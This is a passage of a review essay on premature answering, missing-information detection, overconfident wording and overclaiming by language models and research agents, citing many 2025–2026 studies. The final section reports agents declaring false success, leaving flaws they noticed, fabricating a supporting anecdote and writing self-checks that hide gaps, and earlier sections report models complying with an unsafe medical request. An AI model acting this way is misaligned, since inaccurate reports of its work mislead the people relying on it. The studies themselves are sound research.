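Later attempts draw on more information, but that alone does not explain the pattern, because a model that guesses early can answer again once it has all the information. Each of the 15 models also scored higher in the last group than in the first, so the pattern is not only due to weak models guessing sooner.

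Still, Laban and colleagues only sorted existing conversations and did not make any model wait. The requests that invite an early guess may also be the harder ones. The stopping rule could exaggerate the pattern too, because a conversation ends once an attempt is right. If the researchers counted only the turns that took place, a right first attempt on turn 3 would fall in the last fifth of its conversation, while a wrong one would fall in the middle if the conversation ran to turn 6. Right first attempts would then collect in the last group automatically.

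Better evidence comes from a test they ran to see whether repeating the user's information would help. It used two models and the four tasks with all-or-nothing scoring.

| How the model receives the request | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces as a list, one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 65.3 | 61.8 |
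| One piece per turn, then a final message listing every piece | 76.6 | 66.5 |

In the last row, the model gets the same list as in the second row, but only after a conversation in which it has already given wrong answers, and with a note that they were wrong. GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than in the second row, and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower. The models' own earlier answers are the most likely cause, because the user's earlier messages contained nothing that wasn't in the list. Telling GPT-4o in advance that information might be missing, and that it could ask for it, raised its average by only about one point.

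*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) gave models logic problems that lacked three necessary facts and rejected any answer that came before the model had asked three questions. The models then asked more than three, so models that answer early may be stopping before they have asked all the questions they can. Models also stopped too early more often when more facts were missing. Caution would produce the opposite pattern, though a problem with more missing facts also gives a model more chances to stop too early.

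Certain kinds of information seem to prompt an early answer. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) gave GPT-5 mini the same cases over ten turns but changed when the laboratory results appeared. When they appeared on turn 2, the model gave its first diagnosis on that turn in 88.0% of the cases that depend on such results, with eight turns of information still to come. When they appeared on turn 5, it gave its first diagnosis on that turn in only 16.0% of those cases, perhaps because it had often answered already. The medical students who hurried after a striking early finding made a similar mistake.

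### Medical questions where a direct answer is the mistake

Handler and colleagues measured premature closure with questions that a model should not simply answer. They removed the correct option from 495 multiple-choice questions from American licensing exams and African medical schools, and their instructions allowed the model to choose none of the remaining options. They also used 861 questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians, and 191 adversarial queries in which physicians tried to push a model into unsafe advice. They then repeated all the tests with a safety prompt that told the model to hold back when unsure.

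The table gives each model's rate of premature closure, first without the safety prompt and then with it.

| Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American exams | 55% → 48% | 64% → 42% | 75% → 29% | 78% → 53% | 81% → 65% |
| African exams | 53% → 45% | 68% → 47% | 73% → 34% | 74% → 48% | 82% → 66% |
| HealthBench | 34% → 28% | 21% → 16% | 24% → 16% | 45% → 38% | 25% → 19% |
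| Adversarial queries | 77% → 62% | 74% → 54% | 90% → 76% | 91% → 82% | 59% → 51% |

Without the safety prompt, models picked one of the wrong options about 70% of the time. The HealthBench average was 30%, or about 42% without the 250 questions that had enough context.

Most of those errors came from questions that looked harmless. Physicians judged that 181 questions needed more context but showed no sign of danger, and models answered 73% to 96% of them anyway. Models answered only 5% to 36% of another 180 questions that also lacked context but might have been urgent. When a patient mentioned little more than recurring hand tremors, for example, Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes and advice for the meantime. Handler and colleagues conclude that models react to signs of danger but not to missing information. Their tests cannot show whether models fail to detect that information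 is missing or detect it and answer anyway.

The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because replies in the two groups had to meet different standards. A reply to a harmless-looking question counted as premature unless it asked for clarification, while a reply to an urgent one only had to direct the patient to appropriate care, which an assistant can do with a stock sentence.

Claude Opus 4.7 was the worst of the five models on the exam questions and the best on the adversarial queries, so a single score for premature closure would be misleading. Noticing that no option fits may take a different skill from resisting an unsafe request. Even the best adversarial result was poor. One query described a five-year-old with strong signs of appendicitis and told the model to write notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 3 complied under both prompts, while Gemini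 2.5 Pro refused. Physicians designed these queries to produce failures, so the average of 78% doesn't indicate how models perform in everyday use.

The safety prompt helped every model on every set of questions, though by very different amounts. It reduced Grok 3's accuracy on exam questions that still had a correct option, but the other four models lost only about one point. On HealthBench, when a question had enough context, models asked for more information or referred the patient onward only 3.5% of the time under both prompts, so the safety prompt did not make them needlessly cautious.

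HealthBench rates fell by just 4 to 8 points, perhaps partly because the prompt instructed models to express uncertainty, while a reply to a harmless-looking question had to seek clarification to pass. The ordinary prompt also asked for a "clear, direct" response, which may have encouraged the behavior being tested. GPT-5.4, the judge for the main figures, was also one of the five models tested and had the lowest HealthBench rate, although a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with it fairly well.

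### When the user corrects a wrong start

Giving a model more attempts does not reliably bring it closer to the answer. In the text conversations of *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), 34% of first attempts, 51% of sixth attempts and 26% of tenth attempts were right, though the conversations that reached a tenth attempt may have been the hardest. Laban and colleagues noticed that answers grew longer as a conversation went on, as if each attempt added to the last. Even correct Python programs were 27% longer than those written from a complete request. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, however, later answers were shorter, so longer answers are not a dependable sign of the problem.

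In an example from *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for help polishing a memo for tomorrow's review, and the assistant assumes the review is a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a product launch failed. The assistant accepts the correction and adds causes and remedies, but it keeps the shape of its first answer, so the memo still softens the failure and is written to impress.

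Researchers gave two Gemini models writing, planning and coding tasks with the same information in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 42.8% of the time when an ambiguous request came before the clarification, compared with 50.0% when the clarification came first and 54.2% when all the information came at once. The effect was slightly larger for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Coding suffered most, with a success rate of 24.4%, probably because an early assumption can shape every part of a program. In coding tasks, the models acknowledged the correction 93.5% of the time but changed their work to match only 86.4% of the time.

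However, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed nearly 46% of the tasks even when it had all the information at once, so the order of the information accounts for only about 11 percentage points of its 57% failure rate. Traces of the abandoned interpretation were faint in ordinary conversations, where they averaged 0.18 on the researchers' scale and only 1.2% of replies scored 2 or more. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge that scored the replies.

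In a small follow-up experiment, Lin and colleagues told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and start again from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the traces disappeared. Asking the model to keep several interpretations in mind left more traces than any other method they tried. Assistants often rely on summaries in long conversations, but 62.5% of the summaries turned an open question into a settled one.

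Liu and colleagues offer a rival diagnosis. They think that answering early is a sensible strategy for a model whose training rewards helpfulness and penalizes evasion. In their view, the failure lies in misreading what the user means. A model may take the next piece of information as approval of its last answer, for instance, when the user is still describing the problem. They separate reading a request from carrying it out, which in simplified form gives

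$$P(\text{right answer}) = P(\text{right reading}) \times P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{right reading})$$

If GPT-5.2 correctly carries out 92.7% of clear requests but only 48.5% of requests that arrive in pieces, it must be interpreting about 52% of the piecemeal requests correctly (0.485/0.927).

Their remedy is a second model, the mediator, which reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the assistant to answer. This raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5% to 72.6% and the other two models' scores by 20 and 21 points. Memory aids helped much less. On GPT-4o-mini, a summary added about 1 point and a tool for storing facts added 3, so forgetting is probably not the main problem.

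Liu and colleagues also argue that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap, because the user has left necessary information out of the conversation. But in the experiment, the conversation contains every piece of information by the last turn, and the same pieces in a list are enough for nearly full performance. The mediator works from that same conversation, using a few rules learned from earlier failures.

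The mediator also hides the assistant's old answers and has a rule to ignore what the assistant has said, so its success fits Lin and colleagues' diagnosis just as well. Laban and colleagues came close to separating the two diagnoses when they added a final list that restated the request while the old answers stayed in view. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, and removing the old conversation as well would add about another 14 points. On those figures, both diagnoses are partly right.

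*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a model's own replies can lead it into errors. It tests six abilities in Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns. In one set of tasks, the user repeatedly revises details such as prices, then asks for the current version. Seventeen models averaged 61.3 out of 100 when their earlier replies stayed in the conversation and 75.1 when the researchers deleted them. In another set, the user mentions something important once, such as owning a cat, and much later asks for flowers, some of which are poisonous to cats. Deleting the replies lowered the average on these tasks slightly, from 44.3 to 41.2. A model's earlier replies seem to do harm mainly when they contain outdated information.

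### Acting before the conditions are met

*Hy-MultiTurn* also has 35 tasks in which the assistant should hold back. In one, a user explains that a batch of medicine goes into quarantine only after a formal trigger, such as a signed hold from the head of quality or a failed laboratory test. Over the next turns the user mentions a temperature screenshot, an unsigned draft report and an entry in a shared spreadsheet, none of which is a trigger. The quality manager then wants a table of quarantine actions, people responsible and customer notices for each batch. A good reply records what is known and what is pending, and leaves the actions out.

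The 22 model configurations scored between 49.8 and 64.8 on these tasks. On each of the other five abilities, the best score was at least 71. In the five model families that can run with or without extended reasoning, reasoning raised overall scores by 7 to 14 points but changed scores on these tasks by between −1.4 and +2.6 points. Deleting the models' earlier replies also made little difference (57.3 against 56.5).

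After ruling out other causes, Ye and colleagues conclude that models have an "action prior", a standing tendency to produce the requested table or plan. The term describes the behavior more than it explains it. Both preference ratings and right-or-wrong grading could produce such a tendency. Some of the behavior may also be obedience, since the user does pass on a request for the table, and an assistant could follow that latest instruction over an earlier rule without concluding anything about the batches.

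The scores can't show how often this happens, because they combine partial credit with a zero for any reply that acts too soon, and the researchers chose the 35 tasks from 341 candidates partly for their difficulty. Ye and colleagues examined 1,875 real conversations that an earlier filter had marked as probably faulty, and found that 643 contained one of their six kinds of failure. Acting too soon was the third most common kind. These counts don't give a rate for ordinary use either, because the filter had already removed most of the conversations that went well.

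### Problems that have an answer

Nearly every task in these studies has a correct answer or a response that experts recognize as safe. Laban and colleagues chose such tasks because they are easier to score, and say they have not established whether models get lost in more open-ended work such as creative writing. Their simulated user also states the goal in the first message and has given all the necessary information by the last.

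They think this makes their figures an underestimate, since real users misunderstand terms, lose patience or want things that nobody can deliver. That is plausible for requests with a definite goal, but for exploratory conversation the error could go either way. Lin and colleagues found that writing was the easiest task to correct, with a success rate of 69.3%, so a wrong start may do less damage in prose than in a program. But they could score the writing only because each user eventually said exactly what the text was for, and the graduate student with the frogs might never be able to do so.

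## Whether models know they are guessing, and whether they say so

Handler and colleagues could not tell whether models that answered medical questions too soon had failed to detect that information was missing or had detected it and answered anyway. Better instructions or rewards could help a model that detects missing information, but a model that doesn't would first have to learn how to detect it.

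A model's replies alone can't show whether it knows it is guessing, so researchers look inside open models. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A **probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers to predict some fact about the prompt, such as whether it has an answer. If the probe also works on new prompts, the numbers contain information about that fact. A model can "know" that it is guessing in this limited sense, whether or not it is aware of anything.

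### Reading signals of missing information

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained probes on six open models using six sets of questions. Half the questions were unanswerable. In two sets, these were math problems missing a necessary quantity. In two more, they were questions about a passage that didn't contain the answer. In the last two, they were questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics.

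The researchers scored each probe by how often it rated a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. On new questions from the set they were trained on, the probes averaged 0.94 to 0.98. Probes trained on one set of math problems scored 0.77 to 0.97 on the other, and probes trained on one set of passages scored 0.77 to 0.90 on the other. A classifier that only counted words did far worse on all four sets, so the probes relied on more than vocabulary.

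The evidence is less clear on whether the signal carries over from one kind of missing information to another. Transfer scores between math and one of the passage sets ranged from 0.38 to 0.94, depending on the model and the layer. A probe for questions that nobody can answer scored close to chance on one math set, which might mean that models represent these questions separately from ones that lack information the user could supply. But the unanswerable questions came from different sources than their answerable counterparts, and word counts alone could separate the two with a score of 0.94. When Kamiński and colleagues removed what word counts could predict, the separation weakened in several models, and they leave the question open.

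They also built 423 conversations in which a user reveals the details of a task one at a time, as in Laban and colleagues' tests. The tasks were to solve school math problems, write short Python functions and turn data into sentences. The researchers labeled each of the 1,661 turns by whether the user had yet supplied everything the task required.

Probes trained on single questions failed on multi-turn conversations. In three of the four models tested, they scored between 0.20 and 0.55 in the middle and late layers, where they had worked best before. They classified the information as complete one or two turns too soon in 74% to 98% of conversations.

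Probes trained on the conversations scored about 0.93, but so did a rule based only on the turn number, since early turns usually lack something. Among turns with the same number, the probes scored between 0.76 and 0.86, and a classifier based on word counts in the user's messages did about as well. The models' internal numbers contain information about whether something is missing, but perhaps only because the text does.

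Kamiński and colleagues then used these probes to make models ask a simulated user a clarifying question whenever the probe indicated that something was missing. The simulated user answered each question. The table shows how often each model completed the task.

| How the model behaves | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies normally | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
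| Asks when the probe detects a gap | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| Asks when the true label shows a gap | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Asks equally often, at random turns | 51.0% | 53.7% | 30.0% | 58.4% |
| Asks until the user has nothing left to reveal | 82.0% | 71.9% | 75.4% | 91.5% |
| Restates the user's messages, then answers | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |

The probe was much better than chance at choosing when to ask. Replacing it with the true labels added at most 8 points, so poor detection was not the main obstacle. In most cases, the models gained less from the answers to their questions than from restating the conversation.

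The experiment also gives mixed evidence on whether early answers cause failure. The probe cut Qwen's rate of premature answers from 98% to 43%, yet Qwen completed fewer tasks. When models still answered too soon, they ended up right about as often as in other conversations, because they revised their answers as details arrived. This suggests that early answers weren't the main cause of failure, at least in conversations that averaged only four turns, where a wrong start had little time to do damage. But all four models did better when they kept asking questions until the user had nothing left to reveal than when they replied normally. A real assistant couldn't follow that rule exactly, because it wouldn't know how many details the user had left.

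On single questions, a one-line instruction to abstain did more than the probe, raising the share of correct responses from 32–43% to 58–66%. A response was correct if the model abstained on an unanswerable question or gave the right answer to an answerable one. Half the questions were unanswerable, so a model that abstained at random could not have scored above about 50%. The instructed models must therefore have used some information about which questions had answers, and without the instruction they often answered anyway.

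### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

A probe's success does not prove that the model uses the signal. A probe on the same numbers could probably also detect the prompt's length, but that would not show that the model uses length to decide whether to answer. To show that a signal matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the reply changes. Kamiński and colleagues planned such a test but did not run it.

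Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, did intervene, in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They examined the moment just before a model writes its first word, when it has a score for every word it could write. Their measure is

$$\Delta = z_{\text{commit}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

Here $z_{\text{abstain}}$ is the highest score among openings that lead to an abstention, such as "Unsure", and $z_{\text{commit}}$ is the highest score among all other openings. If $z_{\text{commit}}$ is 12 and $z_{\text{abstain}}$ is 9, $\Delta$ is 3 and the model answers. The sign of $\Delta$ matched whether the full reply answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. $\Delta$ tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, so the scores did reflect the difference, but it stayed positive for 11% to 41% of those questions,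 depending on the model.

Every part of the model adds to $\Delta$ or subtracts from it. Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable dial to each part and trained the dials to raise $\Delta$ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to open every dial, and separately to close them all, and picked out the parts whose dials resisted. These made up about 5% of a typical model. Those that push toward answering tend to sit in earlier layers than those that push toward abstaining. The researchers propose that a model builds up a commitment to answer early on, and that the later push toward abstaining is often too weak to reverse it.

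Amplifying the abstaining parts up to threefold lowered the average rate of wrong commitments (answers to unanswerable questions) from 29.6% to 19.7%, and the rate fell in all ten models. But the rate of abstentions on answerable questions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. The models became more reluctant to answer but no better at judging when they should. If the two kinds of question were equally common, which fits the paper's accuracy figures, the models made about 308 errors per 1,000 questions before the change and 306 after.

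This is less surprising given how the researchers found the abstaining parts. According to their derivation, training tends to close a part's dial when the part adds more to $\Delta$ on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. If such a part pushes toward abstention, it pushes harder when the question has an answer. Removing the abstaining parts also barely changed how well $\Delta$ separated the two kinds of question, whereas removing the answering parts worsened the separation in every model. The late parts therefore seem to discourage answering in general more than they detect missing answers.

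A small classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained on the circuit's activity provides better evidence that models detect more than they act on. It correctly decided whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the models' own preferences, and reduced needless abstentions to 12.7%. It also beat the models on two sets of questions it had not seen. Because the classifier learned from labeled examples, its score shows what information the circuit contains but doesn't show what the model could do unaided.

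Together, these results favor the explanation that models can tell when information is missing and answer anyway, at least for many single questions put to small and mid-sized open models. They are weaker evidence about conversation. The circuit study counted any opening outside its list of abstentions as a commitment, so it would probably have counted a clarifying question as one too. In the frog conversation, the student has not worked out her aims, so a model could detect at most that she has not stated them.

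### Lying, indifference and overstated wording

A model that carries a signal that it is guessing and still writes a confident answer is not necessarily lying. A lie is usually a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. The assistant that told the frog student the matter of age was settled would have lied only if something in it represented the matter as open and it wrote the opposite to mislead her. None of these studies shows that a model aimed to mislead anyone.

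The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from what he called bullshit. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what is true. An assistant would be indifferent in this sense if it called a plan "settled" because the word makes the plan look finished, regardless of its internal signals of confidence.

The assistant's wording might also depend on its evidence but overstate it. If its internal signals implied a 70% chance that restricting the sample to adults would solve the problem, "settled" would be too strong and "may help" about right. An experimenter could distinguish this miscalibrated wording from indifference by changing the internal signal. An indifferent model would still write "settled", while a miscalibrated one would change its wording, though perhaps not enough.

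*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that RLHF makes assistants indifferent to whether what they say is true. Despite its title, the essay does not accuse them of lying. It treats the indifference as a property of the training, so the argument does not require assistants to have beliefs or intentions. The essay offers no new data.

DeVilling's argument starts from the claim that raters prefer fluent, complete replies and penalize doubt. Other researchers' measurements partly support this. Reward models score hedged replies far lower than unhedged ones, though raters themselves showed only a mild dislike of hedges. DeVilling's own evidence is weaker. In one study the essay cites, evaluators preferred a chatbot's medical replies to physicians' replies, but nobody separately checked the accuracy of either. The evaluators may have favored style over truth, or the chatbot's replies may have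 been just as accurate.

DeVilling overstates the next premise, that the reward contains nothing about truth and training therefore cannot favor true statements over convincing ones. Raters mark down many errors, and reinforcement learning on checked answers rewards correctness directly. But neither reward reliably favors honest admissions of doubt, so training can make an assistant both more accurate and more overconfident.

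The essay then applies Frankfurt's definition, under which a statement is bullshit if its force depends on the impression it makes rather than on the evidence. DeVilling concludes that RLHF produces such statements by design. Nguyen and colleagues found that the models they tested were too ready to answer, but that in every model this readiness was clearly related to whether an answer existed. If the models were completely indifferent, there would be no such relationship.

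DeVilling's examples don't settle the question either. In one, a model with no access to a clock gives an exact time for Tokyo, then apologizes when the user challenges it. DeVilling interprets the apology as honesty that appears only when prompted, but an assistant that agrees with any objection would also have apologized. In another, an assistant estimates from "typical shipping times" that a package will arrive in three to five business days. DeVilling calls this a fabrication, although the assistant gives the basis for its estimate.

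Good internal calibration helps users only if it affects the wording of a model's replies. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 70% in each of 50 answers, and 35 are right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if every reply reads "The answer is X", users get no warning that 15 of the answers are wrong.

DeVilling's remedy is to train models toward a "confidence-evidence ratio" of about 1:

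$$\Phi = \frac{E[\text{confidence}]}{E[\text{evidence support}]}$$

DeVilling admits that nobody yet knows how to measure the denominator. The formula also divides one average by another, a flaw that better measurement wouldn't fix. Suppose a model words every answer as 70% certain, when the evidence supports half of the answers at 95% and the other half at 45%. Both averages are 70%, so the ratio is a perfect 1, even though the wording has the uniform tone DeVilling objects to.

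### Where the wording comes from

In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) give a broader account than *The Polite Liar*, treating RLHF as only one influence. They counted expressions of certainty in several kinds of text. "100%" appeared unusually often in newspaper articles, frequently in quotations from people who were absolutely sure, while "50%" was more common in books and Reddit comments. In three of four fine-tuning collections of example conversations, phrases that strengthen a claim outnumbered phrases that weaken it, although many were neutral or ambiguous.

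RLHF has mixed effects on calibration. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which the probabilities that models assigned to their answers became less calibrated after RLHF, while the percentages they stated became more calibrated. This complicates DeVilling's argument because it suggests that preference training can damage a model's ordinary wording without destroying its ability to report doubt when asked for a number.

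The social setting also affects how models express uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in different roles, including an employee trying to impress a boss, a suspect under interrogation, and a citizen addressing a monarch. The models almost always expressed some uncertainty when playing the citizen. The match between confidence and accuracy varied drastically across roles, even though the questions were the same. People hedge to their superiors out of politeness, so a model that learned from human text may have learned hedges that have little to do with doubt. The models tested, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are now old.

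### The gap between internal and stated confidence

More recent studies compare the confidence a model states with the probability it assigns internally to its answer. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the internal probability. One model, Gemma 3 4B, was right 15.7% of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 78 points and from its internal probability by 50. The internal probability was closer to accuracy but still far too high.

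*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The paper calls this a readout failure, meaning a useful signal inside the model does not reach the text.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 30 models and found only a weak link on average between stated and internal confidence, with a stronger link on easier questions. Models tuned to follow instructions often stated higher confidence than base models and were worse calibrated. In some cases, though, their stated confidence was better at ranking answers from more to less certain, which is possible even if all the percentages are too high.

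*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured stated and internal confidence in four models and found a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between them. Stated confidence was worse than internal confidence at predicting whether an answer was right, yet it helped predict whether the model would abstain, even after accounting for internal confidence. So a model may not have one true level of confidence that its words misreport.

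### What confident wording does to readers

Readers respond to the words because they can't see anything else. Zhou and colleagues found that people rely on plain statements about as much as emphatic ones. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports the same test, with geography questions, in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. In every language, people who saw only the opening of a reply relied on it more when its wording was strong than when moderate or weak.

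Those participants had no draft to inspect and would have lost nothing by looking the answer up, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much wording matters in a long conversation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured people's confidence in their own decisions after they received AI advice. On a seven-point scale, they averaged about 5.9 when the system's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The difference was reliable but small, and the cases where the system was certain may also have been easier for people.

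Ulmer and colleagues review experiments in which confident people were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong, while trust in people who hedged held up better. But listeners can adjust their trust this way only if they discover the mistake. The frog student might not discover it until a reviewer asked about the size of her frogs.

### What developers ask for

The leading developers say they want their models' wording to match their confidence. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, states that Claude "avoids conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". It also tells Claude to "engage critically with speculative ideas rather than giving empty validation", which the assistant failed to do when it called the frog idea a major insight. The honesty rules cover only sincere claims, so Claude can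 still brainstorm ideas it would not defend, but the assistant was making a sincere claim when it told the student that the age problem was solved.

The phrase "than it actually has" implies that a model has a single level of confidence. If its internal probability and stated confidence are only loosely related, developers still have to decide which of them its wording should match. Neither is well calibrated in the smaller models that researchers have measured.

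OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator thezvi, the February 2025 version made "Do not lie" a user-level rule, while "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline, the lowest level of authority. The advice to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate was also a guideline. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) listed "expressing uncertainty" among the ways to reduce the impact of errors.

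OpenAI updated the Spec again on August 18, 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior, is partly a target, and OpenAI says its models do not yet follow it perfectly. Developers may therefore be sincere in their stated aims even though models' stated and internal confidence differ, but the gap does show that writing down a norm is not enough to make models follow it.

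### Hedging everything

An assistant can also fail by hedging too much. Anthropic's constitution uses the term "epistemic cowardice" for deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy or placate people, and treats them as a breach of honesty. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would reduce both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". The release notes give no figures, so they don't show whether the update also removed useful caveats.

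Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The table compares three ways it could word the same answers.

| Wording | Wrong answers among the confident ones | Wrong answers among the hedged ones |
|---|---|---|
| Confident every time | 30 of 100 | None given |
| Hedged every time | None given | 30 of 100 |
| Hedged when the internal signal is weak | 5 of 60 | 25 of 40 |

Hedging every answer warns the user that something may be wrong but gives no help in finding it. With selective hedging, a user who checks only the 40 hedged answers finds 25 of the 30 errors. Ulmer and colleagues measure this kind of usefulness with a statistic called Yule's Y:

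$$Y = \frac{\sqrt{ad} - \sqrt{bc}}{\sqrt{ad} + \sqrt{bc}}$$

Here $a$ is the number of hedged wrong answers, $b$ hedged right answers, $c$ confident wrong answers and $d$ confident right answers. Selective hedging gives $a = 25$, $b = 15$, $c = 5$ and $d = 55$, so $Y$ is about 0.62. A value of 1 means the assistant hedged all its wrong answers and none of its right ones. If it hedges everything, $c$ and $d$ are both zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The models that Ulmer and colleagues tested ranged from hedging perfectly to hedging right answers more often than wrong ones.

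Even a well-placed hedge may not tell the user what to do next. Telling the frog student "Age might still be a factor" would have been more honest than saying the matter was settled. But a more useful reply would have been "Adult frogs also differ in size, so you would need to measure them", because it names the missing information and leaves the question open.

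## What it does to research collaboration

A wrong conclusion in research can go unnoticed for months, because a collaborator who reads that an experiment worked has little reason to repeat it. In 2026 several groups let AI agents carry out whole research projects, then went through the logs to compare the agents' reports with what the agents had done.

### Success that did not happen

In Trehan and Chopra's four attempts at machine-learning papers, the agents reported success when experiments had clearly failed. When Claude Code wrote up the results, it called the work "the first ever paper" in its area or claimed "seminal contributions", regardless of the outcome. In one case, the agents went on to test a hypothesis even though their baseline, the existing method they were comparing against, performed 95% below its established level, which made any comparison meaningless.

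Trehan and Chopra think RLHF is the likely cause because it rewards models for being agreeable. They did not test this, and four projects without a controlled comparison could not have settled it. Their account also suggests a simpler explanation. The agent that evaluated each experiment relied on reports written during the experiment and did not examine the raw logs. If a report describes the training as successful, an evaluator that reads nothing else will probably agree, whatever its own training rewarded. Even the one successful paper needed a round of editing with people to tone down its claims.

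Trehan and Chopra quote two accounts of similar behavior from late 2025. *You and your research agent*, by Bissell, Byun and Balsam of the AI company Goodfire, calls it "p-hacking and eureka-ing". P-hacking means trying analyses until one looks significant, and eureka-ing means announcing a discovery on weak evidence. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, by Bubeck and colleagues, says that models "confidently declare victory when numerical signals are still obviously noise".

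In a mathematics example from the same collection, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 for the smallest number of checks that a certain error-correcting code needs. It quickly found an upper limit, then gave a series of faulty arguments that this limit was essentially the answer. One relied on a made-up story that one of the researchers had already asked the question online and received this answer. Another was also wrong but contained the beginnings of the main idea, which they might have missed if they had simply accepted the conclusion.

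*FrontierChallenge* (2026) shows how little a collaborator can learn from an agent's claim that its work is complete. Each of the benchmark's 97 tasks requires a complete set of scientific files, such as data tables, code, figures and a report. Ten models attempted each task in Claude Code, for a total of 970 runs. Of the 849 runs that failed, 641 (75.5%) ended with a message claiming that the work was complete, as did 90.1% of the runs that passed. The table shows what these figures imply.

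| How the run ended | Passed | Failed | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed completion | 109 | 641 | 14.5% |
| Did not claim completion | 12 | 208 | 5.5% |
| All runs | 121 | 849 | 12.5% |

A collaborator who knew nothing about a particular run would give it a 12.5% chance of having passed, and reading the agent's claim that the work was complete should raise that only to 14.5%. But one missing requirement was enough to fail a run. Most configurations averaged more than 80 points out of 100, so many of the false claims probably came from agents that had nearly finished and overlooked something, rather than from agents hiding a major failure.

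### Flaws that agents find and leave in place

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, ran eight models on 100 research tasks based mostly on published papers. They then had another AI agent search all 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure. It reported overclaiming in 78.1% of the runs and a bug or noise presented as an insight in 52.4%. In the most common failure, found in 82.5% of the runs, the model identified a serious flaw while reviewing its own work and delivered the work without fixing it.

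In one such run, an agent compared a simple method for forecasting a building's heating and cooling needs with a neural network that had learned almost nothing. In its self-review, the agent wrote that the main finding was "therefore uninterpretable", but its abstract still opened with the claim that the simple method's error was 22.4% lower. Retraining the network or adding a basic comparison would have taken little effort.

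The percentages may be too high. The auditing agent agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs, but if an audit failed a quality check, the agent had to list at least five more issues on the next attempt. Fei and colleagues are also less confident in labels that depend on judging an agent's reasoning, including the one for unfixed flaws.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested a similar behavior by changing the data and keeping the question the same. When the researchers removed the evidence for the expected answer, the agents stated in 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they gave the expected answer anyway. They both pointed out the problem and withheld the expected answer in only about 6% of all such runs. When the researchers reversed the evidence, the agents followed it in 61% of runs and kept the old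 answer in 30%. The agents may have remembered the expected answer from the scientific literature, which would partly explain the result. Either way, a collaborator who read only the final answer would not learn that the data no longer supported it.

An agent can also check its work in a way that cannot reveal its own mistake. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to confirm that all its planned experiments had finished. It built the program's list of experiments from an incomplete schedule, so the program reported "41/41" although four planned experiments had never started. In later reviews, the agent relied on that result instead of consulting the original plan.

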